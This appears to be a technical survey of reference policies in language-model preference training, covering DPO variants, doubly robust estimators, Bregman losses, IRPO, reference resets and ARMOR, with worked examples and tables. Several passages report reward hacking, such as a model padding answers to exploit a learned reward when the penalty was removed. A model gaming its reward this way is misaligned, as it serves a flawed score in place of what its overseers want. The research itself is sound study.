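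This task used a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, with another reward model as the true judge. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of the alternatives peaked after 30 to 40 percent of the data and then declined. IS-DPO kept improving or levelled off, at a divergence of about 30 nats. χPO also avoided the decline.

The weights produced much of this stability by shrinking towards zero. If training lowers the log-probability of both answers by 5 nats, the pair's weight falls to about 0.00005 and the pair has almost no effect on the rest of training. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the ratios shrank during training and compared the result to early stopping.

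They also trained on Anthropic's dialogues and on UltraFeedback at β = 0.05. GPT-4 compared the dialogue answers with the dataset's preferred answers. MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, has a maximum score of 10.

| | Anthropic dialogues | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% ± 0.6 | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| χPO | 67.2% ± 1.4 | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 74.0% ± 0.9 | 6.33% | 5.44 |

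If the assumed source is wrong, so is the denominator of every weight. In the coverage table, suppose the policy has reached the regularised optimum and gives C 37 percent of the time, but the other model wrote the data. Each C should have a weight of 37, because the policy gives it 37 times as often as the source does. Dividing by the reference's probability instead gives a weight of 3.7. The weighted data then look like data from a policy that gives C only 5 percent of the time.

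Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the source to test this, but their dialogue experiment used answers that did not come from their reference policy. IS-DPO beat DPO by 3 points there, so the gain can't come from an exact correction to the current policy. The fading weights are a more likely explanation.

### A correction that tolerates one wrong model

Xu and colleagues estimate how often people would prefer an answer from a given policy π to one from the source. They combine importance weights with a model of people's preferences, so that the method can still work if one of them is wrong. The preference model ĝ(y, y′) predicts the chance that people prefer y to y′. The method also uses an estimate μ̂ of the source. If no suitable model of the source already exists, they fit μ̂ to both answers in every pair, whereas Rafailov and colleagues used only the preferred answers.

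For a pair y₁, y₂, let Z be 1 if the person preferred y₁ and 0 otherwise, and let w(y) = π(y)/μ̂(y). The estimator averages the following quantity over the dataset:

½ E_{y∼π}[ĝ(y, y₁) + ĝ(y, y₂)] + ½ [w(y₁) − w(y₂)] [Z − ĝ(y₁, y₂)].

The first part uses the preference model ĝ to predict preferences for new answers from π. The second part takes the model's errors on the recorded pairs and reweights them to represent π. If ĝ is right, those errors average to zero whatever the weights are. If μ̂ is right, the average of the reweighted errors cancels the mistake in the first part. The estimate converges to the truth if either model is right, a property statisticians call double robustness.

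Suppose the source gives answer A 90 percent of the time and answer C otherwise, and that people prefer C to A 80 percent of the time. A policy that always gives C wins 77 percent of comparisons with the source, if identical answers count as half a win. A preference model that estimates that people prefer C to A 60 percent of the time, instead of 80, predicts a win rate of 59 percent.

| | Preference model right | Preference model wrong |
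|---|---|---|
| Source estimate right (C at 10%) | 77% | 77% |
| Source estimate wrong (C at 20%) | 77% | 68% |

When both models are wrong, the estimate is 9 points too low, which is the preference model's 18-point error multiplied by the 50 percent error in the weight for C. Xu and colleagues' bound on the trained policy's shortfall also multiplies the two errors, whereas their bound for PPO contains the full error in the reward and their bound for DPO contains the full error in the source estimate. These are upper limits, and the full error does not always carry through to DPO's policy.

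To test the estimator, Xu and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews. They simulated people's preferences with a sentiment classifier, which gave a true rate of 68.1 percent for preferring its reviews to the original model's. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the source with a version of the model before fine-tuning, or both, and repeated each test 500 times. With both wrong, the error was large and hardly improved beyond 800 pairs. It was substantially smaller when either one was right, and close to zero at 1,500 pairs when both were.

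They then trained policies to maximise this estimate minus a KL penalty. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4o-mini clearly preferred their method's outputs to those of PPO and DPO. They suspect that DPO did poorly because its reference came from a different dataset. On Anthropic's dialogues, the version with a Bradley–Terry preference model won 57 percent of comparisons with PPO but only matched DPO. A version with a more general preference model did best. They did not deliberately corrupt the models in these runs, so the evidence for double robustness in training is less direct than in the film-review test.

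The method also uses μ̂ twice, in the weights and as the reference in the KL penalty. A team that wants to stay near a trusted policy would need to use that policy in the penalty and keep μ̂ for the weights. The method still needs coverage, because the theory requires the ratio of π to the source to be bounded. In practice, Xu and colleagues clip large weights to keep training stable, which brings back some of the bias. In the example, the correct weight for C is 10. Capping it at 5 would lower the estimate to 68 percent when the preference model is wrong, even with a perfect record of the source.

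## Estimating the unknown optimum's likelihood ratio from preference pairs

Nobody can compute the probabilities of the regularised optimum π*, but a team can estimate how much more probable π* makes one answer than another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward difference between two answers equals the log-odds that people prefer one to the other. If people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability p, dividing the closed form for y₁ by the closed form for y₂ gives

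π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

The normalising sum Z cancels, as it does in DPO. In the three-answer example at β = 1, people prefer C to A 88 percent of the time, or at odds of 7.39 to 1, while the reference policy's odds of C to A are 1 to 7. C is therefore 7.39/7 = 1.06 times as probable as A under the optimal policy, and the same calculation makes B 0.78 times as probable as A. The probabilities add up to one, so A's is 1/(1 + 0.78 + 1.06) = 0.35, and the ratios then give B's and C's.

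The same reasoning works for any number of answers. If two policies have the same probability ratio for every pair of answers, one is a constant multiple of the other, and the constant must be 1 because each policy's probabilities sum to one. A language model's probabilities sum to one by construction, so training only has to match the ratios.

The formula avoids the normalising sum, but the ratio still depends on the reference, so a tenfold error in the reference's odds becomes a tenfold error in the odds of π*.

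### Matching the ratio with a Bregman divergence

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, build a family of losses on this idea. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, they compare

R_data = (1 − p)/p and R = [π(y_l)π_ref(y_w) / (π(y_w)π_ref(y_l))]^β,

where p is now the probability that people prefer y_w. R_data is the true odds against the preferred answer, and R is the odds that the policy implies. In terms of the margins from the discussion of DPO, R = exp(−β(m − m_ref)). A policy for which R equals R_data on every pair is π*.

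To measure the gap between the two, they use a Bregman divergence, which is built from a convex function h:

B_h(R_data || R) = h(R_data) − h(R) − h′(R)(R_data − R).

This is the height of the curve h above its tangent at R, measured at R_data. If h is strictly convex, the height is zero only when R equals R_data.

A dataset contains labels instead of probabilities, so R_data is unknown. It affects training only through the term h′(R)R_data, which has a convenient average. The label "y_w beats y_l" occurs with probability p, and p × R_data = 1 − p is the probability of the opposite label. The term therefore has the same average as h′(R) over pairs with their labels reversed, and reversing a label turns R into 1/R. Up to a constant, the loss for one labelled pair is

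h′(R)R − h(R) − h′(1/R).

DPO is the case h(R) = ½[R log R − (1 + R) log(1 + R)]. The first two terms of the loss then add up to ½ log(1 + R), and the third term also equals ½ log(1 + R), so the loss is log(1 + R) = −log σ(β(m − m_ref)). Choosing h(R) = (R − 1)² gives a least-squares loss, R² − 2/R. Given enough data and a flexible enough network, all these losses lead to the same policy. χPO has a different optimum because it changes the divergence from the reference.

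The choice of h determines how much weight each pair gets before training reaches the optimum. Kim and colleagues recommend scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA), which uses h(R) = (R^(1+λ) − R)/(4λ(1 + λ)), with λ above −1. Each update raises β(m − m_ref) for the pair, weighted by R/(1 + R) in DPO and by (R^(1+λ) + R^(−λ))/4 in SBA. The factor of 4 makes the two weights equal at the start of training.

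| | R | DPO | SBA, λ = −0.5 | SBA, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy disagrees with the label | 10 | 0.91 | 1.58 | 7.98 |
| Start of training | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Policy agrees with the label | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

SBA is designed to give more weight than DPO to pairs that the policy already ranks confidently. It also gives more weight to pairs where the policy contradicts the label, some of which are mislabelled. SBA's weight has no upper limit, whereas DPO's never exceeds 1. When λ is positive, SBA's loss for a pair with only one label also has no lower limit, unlike DPO's. Kim and colleagues found very large gradients at small R and clipped R at 0.01 in their dialogue experiments, which corresponds to a 99 percent chance that people prefer the chosen answer.

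### Results with the Bregman losses

They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues at β = 0.1. GPT-4 compared the answers to 100 test prompts with the dataset's preferred answers.

| | Win rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 33.5% | 3.51 |
| DPO | 48.5% | 2.80 |
| DPO with a χ² penalty | 53.5% | 2.37 |
| Least-squares loss | 50.5% | 2.91 |
| SBA | 57.0% | 3.01 |

With 100 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so SBA's lead of 8.5 points over DPO could be chance. The evidence from Reddit summaries is stronger. SBA won 61 percent of comparisons there and DPO won 47 percent, and SBA led at every sampling temperature tested.

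Their main result is a length-controlled score of 55.9 percent on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 53.7 for SimPO and 48.2 for DPO. For this run, they replaced the log-ratio in the SBA loss with SimPO's length-normalised score. SimPO uses no reference policy, so the result is evidence for SBA's weighting of pairs but not for estimating π*. In a run with Mistral-7B that did use the log-ratio, SBA raised DPO's score from 15.1 to 19.1 percent.

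### The chosen answers as an implicit reference

Kim and colleagues keep whatever reference the team supplies. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, replace it with a policy that they never see. They treat the chosen answers in a dataset as samples from a winning policy, π_w, and the rejected answers as samples from a losing policy, π_l. Their method, implicit policy regularised preference optimisation (IRPO), maximises

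E_π[r(y) − β log π_l(y)] − β KL(π || π_w).

The penalty keeps the learned policy near the chosen answers, and the extra reward term steers it away from answers typical of the rejected set. The optimum is proportional to

[π_w(y)/π_l(y)] exp(r(y)/β),

so the ratio of the two unseen policies takes the place of the reference.

Jang and colleagues estimate this ratio with a classifier, a second network trained to output d(y), the probability that an answer y comes from the chosen set. With equally many chosen and rejected answers, the best possible classifier gives d = π_w/(π_w + π_l), so d/(1 − d) = π_w/π_l. They use DPO's loss but replace the reference margin with the difference in log(d/(1 − d)) between the preferred and rejected answers. They also test a version that divides the log-probabilities and the classifier's terms by answer length.

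Suppose one source model wrote both answers in every pair, giving answer y probability μ(y), and let w(y) again be the chance that people prefer y to a random answer from that model. Then π_w = 2μw and π_l = 2μ(1 − w). When we divide π_w by π_l, μ cancels and the ratio is w/(1 − w).

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Chosen answers | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Rejected answers | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
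| Ratio of chosen to rejected | 0.71 | 1.77 | 4.34 |
| IRPO's optimum at β = 1 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| Usual optimum, source as reference | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Unlike the source, the implicit reference ranks all three answers correctly, but it also discards any caution in the source. If a careful person wrote the answers and gave C only 1 percent of the time, IRPO's optimum would still give C 86 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent when the person's policy is the reference. The optimum may also be less fluent, because any answer with the same reward as A gets the same probability as A, however rarely the source would write it.

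Jang and colleagues prove that their optimum earns at least as much true reward as the usual one if three conditions hold for any two answers:

- Relative to the reference, the winning policy favours the better answer.
- Relative to the reference, the losing policy favours the worse answer.
- The reference gives the worse answer at least as much probability as the better one.

The first two hold in the example because w rises with the reward. They can fail if labellers reward something other than quality, such as length. The third also holds in the example, but it is implausible for a language model, since it would make a string of random characters at least as probable as a good answer. Like the guarantee for cloned references, the theorem covers true reward but not closeness to a trusted policy.

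For long answers, the classifier's contribution is probably small. Even if it is 99 percent confident about both answers in a pair, the implicit reference margin is only 9.2 nats, whereas Yang and colleagues measured ordinary reference margins with a standard deviation of about 47. Without length normalisation, IRPO should therefore behave much like DPO with the reference deleted. Jang and colleagues compared IRPO with fixed margins between 0.3 and 1.4, but a margin of zero would have measured the classifier's contribution more directly.

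They tested IRPO with four combinations of model and data, tuning each method separately. These are the length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| | DPO | SimPO | IRPO | IRPO with length normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first dataset | 39.0 | 43.5 | 40.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, second dataset | 46.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 52.3 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 15.1 | 21.8 | 12.9 | 17.8 |
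| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 25.4 | 32.8 | 28.1 | 28.0 |

The length-normalised version beat DPO in all four settings, but it beat SimPO in only one. On Arena-Hard, it scored below DPO with both Llama datasets. The largest gain over DPO that Jang and colleagues report is 15.4 points in raw win rate, for Mistral-7B-Instruct. IRPO's answers in that setting were twice as long as DPO's, and the gain was 2.7 points after correcting for length.

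IRPO's clearest advantage is that it needs less tuning than SimPO. A single run took longer (3.7 hours, compared with 1.5 for SimPO), but the full search over settings took 11 hours instead of 27. IRPO did not preserve the starting model's other skills. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 78.1 to 54.6 percent. DPO's explicit reference did not protect this skill either, and accuracy fell to 51.2 percent.

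### When the log-ratio is the right reward

DPO and the Bregman losses that extend it assume that β log(π/π_ref) is the right way to express a reward through a policy. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, ask when this is true without starting from a KL penalty. They treat training as a Bayesian update, with the reference as the prior and some property of the answers, such as being safe, as the evidence. Dividing the updated policy by the reference isolates the effect of the evidence. After normalising, they call the result the differential information distribution:

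q(y) ∝ π(y)/π_ref(y).

For the optimum in the three-answer example, q gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

Let q* be this distribution for the target policy, the one a team wants to reach. Won and colleagues prove that if people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(β log q*(y₁) − β log q*(y₂)), then β log(π/π_ref), plus any constant, is the only form of reward for which fitting the preferences gives the target policy. A reward of β log π would fit the same preferences perfectly, but the fitted policy would be q* itself, because that reward leaves out the reference.

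The theorem depends on where the labels come from. In the construction that Won and colleagues use, nobody judges the answers. The chosen answers come from the reference, the rejected ones come from another policy π_l, and the label records which policy wrote which answer. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that y₁ is the chosen answer are then the difference in log(π_ref/π_l) between y₁ and y₂. These labels have the required form only if

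π_ref/π_l ∝ (π*/π_ref)^β,

where π* is the target. In other words, moving from the rejected answers to the reference must change the odds in the same direction as moving from the reference to the target.

Solving for π_l gives the ideal source of rejected answers, π_ref(π_ref/π*)^β, up to normalisation. In the example at β = 1, this source produces A 89 percent of the time, B 9 percent and C 2 percent. C would then win 88 percent of labelled comparisons with A, matching people's preferences, and DPO would recover π*. But a team would need to know π* to construct this source, as Won and colleagues acknowledge.

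If a team takes the rejected answers from another model, DPO amplifies any difference between the two models. Suppose the other model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01. C is then ten times as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, and DPO's target gives C 55 percent of the time, whether or not anybody likes C.

Won and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that it is equivalent to ordering the three policies by their margins. Their proof assumes margins so large that every preference is nearly certain, and such preferences barely constrain a ratio. Log-odds of 10 and 20 give preference probabilities that differ by less than 0.00005, but the ratios they imply differ by a factor of 22,000.

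In a synthetic test built to satisfy the condition, DPO came closer to the target than SLiC, ORPO, SimPO and Cal-DPO. Won and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B on two instruction datasets, using either the log-ratio or β log π as the reward. A separate reward model gave higher scores to the policies trained with the log-ratio. They conclude that the labels in these datasets describe the change from the reference to the target. A simpler explanation is that the reference keeps the text sensible, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

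During DPO training on both datasets, the log-probability of the chosen answers fell. Won and colleagues attribute this to preferences that reward many different qualities, which spread the policy's probability over more answers. The DPO loss also allows the fall because it constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of a pair's two answers, so both can lose probability to answers outside the data. They tested a variant that raises the probability of the chosen answers without raising that of the rejected ones. It did better than DPO on knowledge questions, but after training on one dataset it scored 24.0 percent on Arena-Hard, compared with 25.4 to 30.0 percent for DPO at different values of β.

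### Wrong labels and missing comparisons

The optimum's margin is m_ref + Δr/β, and Δr is estimated from the log-odds of the labels, so a β below 1 magnifies any error in the labels. Suppose two answers are equally good, but labellers prefer length and choose the longer one 55 percent of the time. At β = 1, this bias inflates the longer answer's probability relative to the shorter one's by a factor of 1.2 under the estimated optimum. At β = 0.1 the factor is 7.4, and at β = 0.01 it is about 500 million, although training normally stops well before the factor gets that large. A team that lowers β because it distrusts its reference therefore relies more on the accuracy of its labels.

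Sampling error grows in the same way. To estimate the optimum's ratio between C and A with a standard error of a factor of two, a team would need about 20 labels of that pair at β = 1 and about 2,000 at β = 0.1.

Random mistakes cause a different problem by making the preference odds inconsistent. If labellers flip 10 percent of their choices, the odds in favour of C over A fall from 7.4 to 4.1. The odds of C over B and of B over A both fall to 2.17, which together imply odds of 4.7 for C over A. No policy can match all three, so the Bregman losses can then have different optima, and the choice of h affects the result even with unlimited data.

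Suppose the labels are perfect but the dataset compares only A with B. Any policy that makes B 0.78 times as probable as A then fits the data exactly. The policy could give A, B and C probabilities of 0.56, 0.44 and 0, or the correct 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37, or 0.06, 0.04 and 0.90. Kim and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every pair of answers has a positive probability of appearing in the data, which a finite dataset cannot ensure. If each answer had its own parameter and training began at the reference, DPO would leave C's probability at 0.12. A neural network shares its parameters among answers, so C's probability could rise or fall. IRPO's estimate of the implicit reference at C is also a guess, because its classifier was never trained on C.

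Comparing B with C would give the ratio of C's probability to A's without a direct comparison of the two, because the ratios multiply. B is 0.78 times as probable as A, and C is 1.36 times as probable as B, so C is 1.06 times as probable as A. Longer chains of comparisons work the same way, but each comparison adds its own labelling error, divided by β.

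## Resetting, replacing or dropping the reference in language-model training

A penalty for moving away from the reference limits the damage from errors in the reward, but it also passes on the reference's tendencies. Teams that want a model to find solutions its starting version rarely produced therefore often reset the reference during training, combine it with other models or remove the penalty.

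### Good answers that the reference rarely gives

Under the regularised optimum, the ratio between the probabilities of two answers with the same reward is the same as under the reference. If one correct proof is 15 times as likely as another under the reference, it is also 15 times as likely under the optimum, and lowering β does not change that ratio. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that the same holds for a forward-KL penalty. The result matters most for checkable rewards, because they usually give 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one.

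Learned rewards are seldom exactly equal. At β = 0.001, a difference of 0.1 between two rewards, which may be only noise in the reward model, multiplies the odds by about 10^43.

GX-Chen and colleagues count both cases as collapse, because they call a policy diverse only if it gives every high-reward answer a high probability. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, uses a weaker standard, the filtered model, which is the reference restricted to its correct answers. With a reward of 0 or 1, the regularised optimum approaches the filtered model as β tends to zero. Of all the policies that are always correct, the filtered model is closest to the reference. If the reference is right 10 percent of the time, the distance is log 10, or 2.3 nats. The filtered model keeps all the variety the reference had among its correct answers, so by this standard the closed form does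 not cause collapse.

Trained models nevertheless lose variety. Dymetman cites several studies in which training on checkable rewards made models more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt but less likely to solve it within many attempts, sometimes less likely than before training. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. They tried several values of β and random seeds, and in all but one run the model ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model favoured. Unless the original model almost never wrote 2, these trained policies favour one number more strongly than the optimal policy does.

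In a small example from Dymetman, a policy writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the answer is correct if the first and last tokens match. Its choice of last token can depend only on the middle one, so it cannot represent the filtered model. At β = 0.2, gradient ascent put 97 percent of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97 percent on just one of them. The policy class contains a policy that spreads its probability over all three repeated sequences in the reference's proportions. This policy is always correct and closer to the reference than any single sequence, so it scores higher on the objective at every β. The final collapse onto one sequence must therefore come from the training process, although Dymetman attributes the collapse to the limited policy class. Dymetman also saw collapse when the class did contain the filtered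 model, and blames the steep pull towards correct answers early in training.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising expected reward, and a KL penalty only opposes that pressure. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so the penalty no longer has to prevent collapse.

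GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward in a different way. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), picks an anchor z, the good answer that the reference gives most often. Every answer y that scores above a threshold then receives the reward

r(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)).

Putting this into the closed form cancels π_ref(y), so all the good answers have the same probability under the optimum. The change in reward can be tiny. If the reference gives the anchor 10 percent of the time and another good answer once in a million, the rare answer's reward rises by 11.5β, or about 0.01 at β = 0.001. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many MARA runs wrote the two numbers about equally often. On open-ended questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave an average of 4.0 distinct kinds of answer when trained with GRPO, 4.1 with MARA using the reverse KL, and 4.6 with MARA using the forward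 KL. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the gain with the forward KL is larger than the noise.

MARA removes the reference's influence only where the reward is high. This is useful if the reward is right, but if the checker wrongly accepts a strange answer that the reference gives once in a million samples, MARA's optimum makes that answer as likely as the most ordinary correct one.

### Resetting the reference

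A reset replaces the reference with the current policy partway through training. Suppose each round of training reaches its optimum before the next reset. The first round gives π₁ ∝ π_ref exp(r/β). The second uses π₁ as its reference, so π₂ ∝ π₁ exp(r/β) ∝ π_ref exp(2r/β). After k rounds,

π_k ∝ π_ref exp(kr/β),

which is the optimum of a single round with the original reference and a penalty of β/k. In the three-answer example, two rounds at β = 1 give the probabilities that one round gives at β = 0.5.

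| Rounds at β = 1 | A | B | C | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | | |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.83 |

The recorded penalty falls from round to round, while the policy moves steadily away from the original reference. Resets also do not correct mistakes in the original reference. The factor π_ref stays in the formula, so equally rewarded answers keep their original odds relative to each other, and any error in the reward counts k times after k rounds.

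In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that resetting the reference and lowering β are not equivalent in practice, although the algebra above suggests they are. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, with a large "gold" reward model standing in for people's true preferences. The gold model labelled the data for a smaller reward model, which supplied the reward for training the policies. They reset the reference every 200 steps and measured how often the gold model scored a policy's summaries above those in the dataset.

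| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

For the smaller Pythia model, no fixed β worked as well as resetting the reference. Ackermann and colleagues compared a run with resets at β = 0.3 with a run without them at β = 0.06. By step 1,200 both had reached about the same training reward, as the algebra predicts, but the run with resets had a clearly higher gold reward. Keeping the original reference and lowering β to β/k in the kth round helped, though not as much as resetting.

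Ackermann and colleagues explain this by the path that training takes. After each reset, the reward rises quickly and the gradient is large. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, and so do sharpness (the most that the reward drops under small random changes to the network's parameters) and the training reward model's error on the policy's own answers. They conclude that training past the plateau moves the policy to a flatter region, where the learned reward is more accurate, and that the next round benefits from starting there. A high reward that vanishes after a slight change to the parameters is more likely to come from a flaw in the reward model than from a real improvement. Lowering β instead of resetting gives the same optimum but doesn't hold the policy near the good region found in the previous round.

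The supporting theory assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes gradually between similar actions, so it does not strictly cover language models. A more direct test of whether flatness helps dropped the KL penalty and penalised the size of the gradient instead. On general instructions, this gave win rates of 18.5, 29.2 and 59.2 percent for models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, compared with 16.9, 27.6 and 52.8 percent for a fixed KL penalty. Resets gave 17.4, 27.1 and 49.2 percent, beating the fixed penalty only for the smallest model. The experiment supports the idea that flatness helps, but the large benefit of resets on summaries does not carry over to every task. Resets also did little for DPO, perhaps because it has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to exploit.

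### Several references at once

Instead of choosing between an old reference and a new one, a team can penalise distance from both. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, solve the general problem. If reference π_i has weight α_i and the weights add up to one, the optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π₁(y)^α₁ π₂(y)^α₂ ⋯ exp(r(y)/β).

The single equivalent reference is therefore the normalised geometric mean of the separate references. Suppose a careful model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01, a less careful one gives them 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and both have equal weight. The combined reference gives C 3.2 percent of the time. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives C 15 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if the careful model is the only reference and 37 percent if the less careful one is.

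If any reference gives an answer zero probability, so does the combination. Language models rarely give exactly zero, so a low probability from one reference usually makes a bad answer less likely without ruling it out. Under a forward-KL penalty, the equivalent reference is the ordinary average, which gives nonzero probability to any answer that at least one of the references does.

Aminian and colleagues also bound the error from learning the reward with n preference pairs. They assume that rewards are bounded, that the set of candidate reward functions is finite, and that the combined reference covers the policies near it. The shortfall from the regularised optimum is then of order 1/n in the penalised objective and 1/√n in plain reward. With the forward KL, both are of order 1/√n. The 1/n bound contains the factor 128e^(4R)R², where R is the largest reward, and this factor is already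 about 7,000 at R = 1. They also assume that the preference pairs are sampled from the combined reference. Sampling from it is difficult for language models, because normalising a geometric mean of whole-answer probabilities requires a sum over all answers.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, apply the two-reference case to online training. One reference is the starting model π₀, with weight α, and the other is the current policy π_t, with weight 1 − α. Standard methods already keep each update near the current policy by clipping, and He and colleagues argue that enforcing the two limits separately confines the policy to the region that satisfies both. In their method, dual-regularised advantage regression (DAR), the model samples answers and then trains on them as if they were demonstrations. Each answer has the weight

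(π₀(y)/π_t(y))^α exp(A(y)/β),

where A is the answer's reward minus the average for its prompt.

The closed form shows where this leads. If every update reached its optimum and the scale of the rewards stayed fixed, the policy's log-ratio to the starting model would follow

log(π_{t+1}/π₀) = (1 − α) log(π_t/π₀) + r/β + constant.

Apart from the constant, this settles at r/(αβ), which is the ordinary optimum for the starting model with a penalty of αβ. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, values from He and colleagues' tests, the effective penalty is 0.005. The second reference therefore affects how fast the policy approaches the optimum more than where that optimum is. With α = 0, the method resets the reference at every update, so the effective penalty tends to zero and the policy has no fixed optimum to approach. DAR also rescales the rewards in each batch, so the actual target shifts somewhat from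 batch to batch.

He and colleagues first added the second penalty to ordinary PPO and changed nothing else. This version won 60.4 percent of comparisons with ordinary PPO on a helpfulness task. They then trained Qwen2-7B with DAR, using a larger model's ratings as the reward, and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's.

| | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
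|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.9% | 80.6% | 82.9% |
| GRPO | 83.0% | 86.9% | 85.5% |
| DAR | 98.3% | 93.2% | 85.8% |

Some of DAR's lead must come from the weighted training, since versions that kept both references but used standard reinforcement learning were less stable. Lowering α raised win rates and made answers longer, but at α = 0 the model exploited the reward by writing needlessly long answers, 8 percent of which lacked the token that ends an answer. A small pull towards the starting model was enough to prevent this.

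### Staying near the best model so far

A team can also choose the new reference by its validation results. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems without a penalty. The training reward rose steadily, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME, which they used for validation, peaked around step 140 and then fell. The model had learned behaviours that worked on its training problems but did not generalise. This was not the usual exploitation of a learned reward, because training and validation both checked the final answer.

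They went back to the best checkpoint, made it the reference and resumed training with a KL penalty with coefficient β. At β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline. At β = 1, the model stayed stable but stopped improving. When they used the original base model as the reference instead, performance deteriorated quickly.

After 100 further steps, Huang and colleagues measured both directions of the divergence. Raising β had greatly reduced the reverse KL, but the forward KL, which grows when the policy drops answers that the reference often gives, had fallen much less. They attribute the dropped solutions to the reverse KL, which penalises such losses only weakly. This cannot fully explain the result, because their main runs used K3 in the loss, which at each token follows the gradient of the forward KL. K2, which follows the reverse KL, gave the same pattern of delay and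 stagnation. Both penalties are averaged over answers sampled from the policy, so once the policy stops producing a solution, they provide almost no signal to restore it.

Their method, ARMOR, avoids this by using the reference as a source of answers. For each problem, the current policy writes 15 answers and the reference supplies one correct answer, chosen from four attempts. Training skips problems for which the reference has no correct answer. The method also replaces the policy's probability π in the update with a mixture, απ + (1 − α)π_ref, where α is close to one. This loosens the clipping for tokens that the reference favours. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.01 under the old policy and 0.6 under the reference. Within one batch, ordinary clipping stops rewarding increases once the token's probability reaches 0.013, whereas the mixture raises that limit to about 0.024 when α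 = 15/16.

The next table compares the best checkpoint with the model after at least 200 more steps of ARMOR. The scores are accuracies averaged over 32 attempts per problem. AMC is another set of competition problems.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, best checkpoint | 37.1% | 15.2% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after ARMOR | 43.0% | 18.1% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, best checkpoint | 37.0% | 28.1% | 71.7% |
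| Qwen3-8B-Base, after ARMOR | 48.1% | 34.5% | 80.4% |

Huang and colleagues selected checkpoints by their 2024 AIME scores, so the other two columns are the fairer test. The share of problems that the models solved at least once in 16 attempts also rose, by less than 2 percentage points on average, so the models became more accurate without losing variety. Models trained without the reference's answers still declined eventually. When training used those answers but not the mixture, it was stable but levelled off at a lower score.

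ARMOR can reset its reference too. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, resetting every 80 to 160 steps gave better final results than never resetting. With Qwen3-8B-Base, resetting at every step improved results quickly at first, but training then became unstable. Doing so for only the first 110 or 180 steps and then freezing the reference gave the best results. This agrees with what He and colleagues saw at α = 0. A reference that always moves with the policy limits how far the policy moves in each step, but not how far it moves in total.

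### Training without a penalty

Several published recipes for reasoning models remove the penalty. One is DAPO, an open training method based on GRPO. As Dymetman summarises the argument, the penalty is needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two openly released families of language models, among those trained without the penalty, but add that Kimi K2's developers kept it for stability. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 also kept the penalty, but with a β of only 0.001 and a reference that was updated during training.

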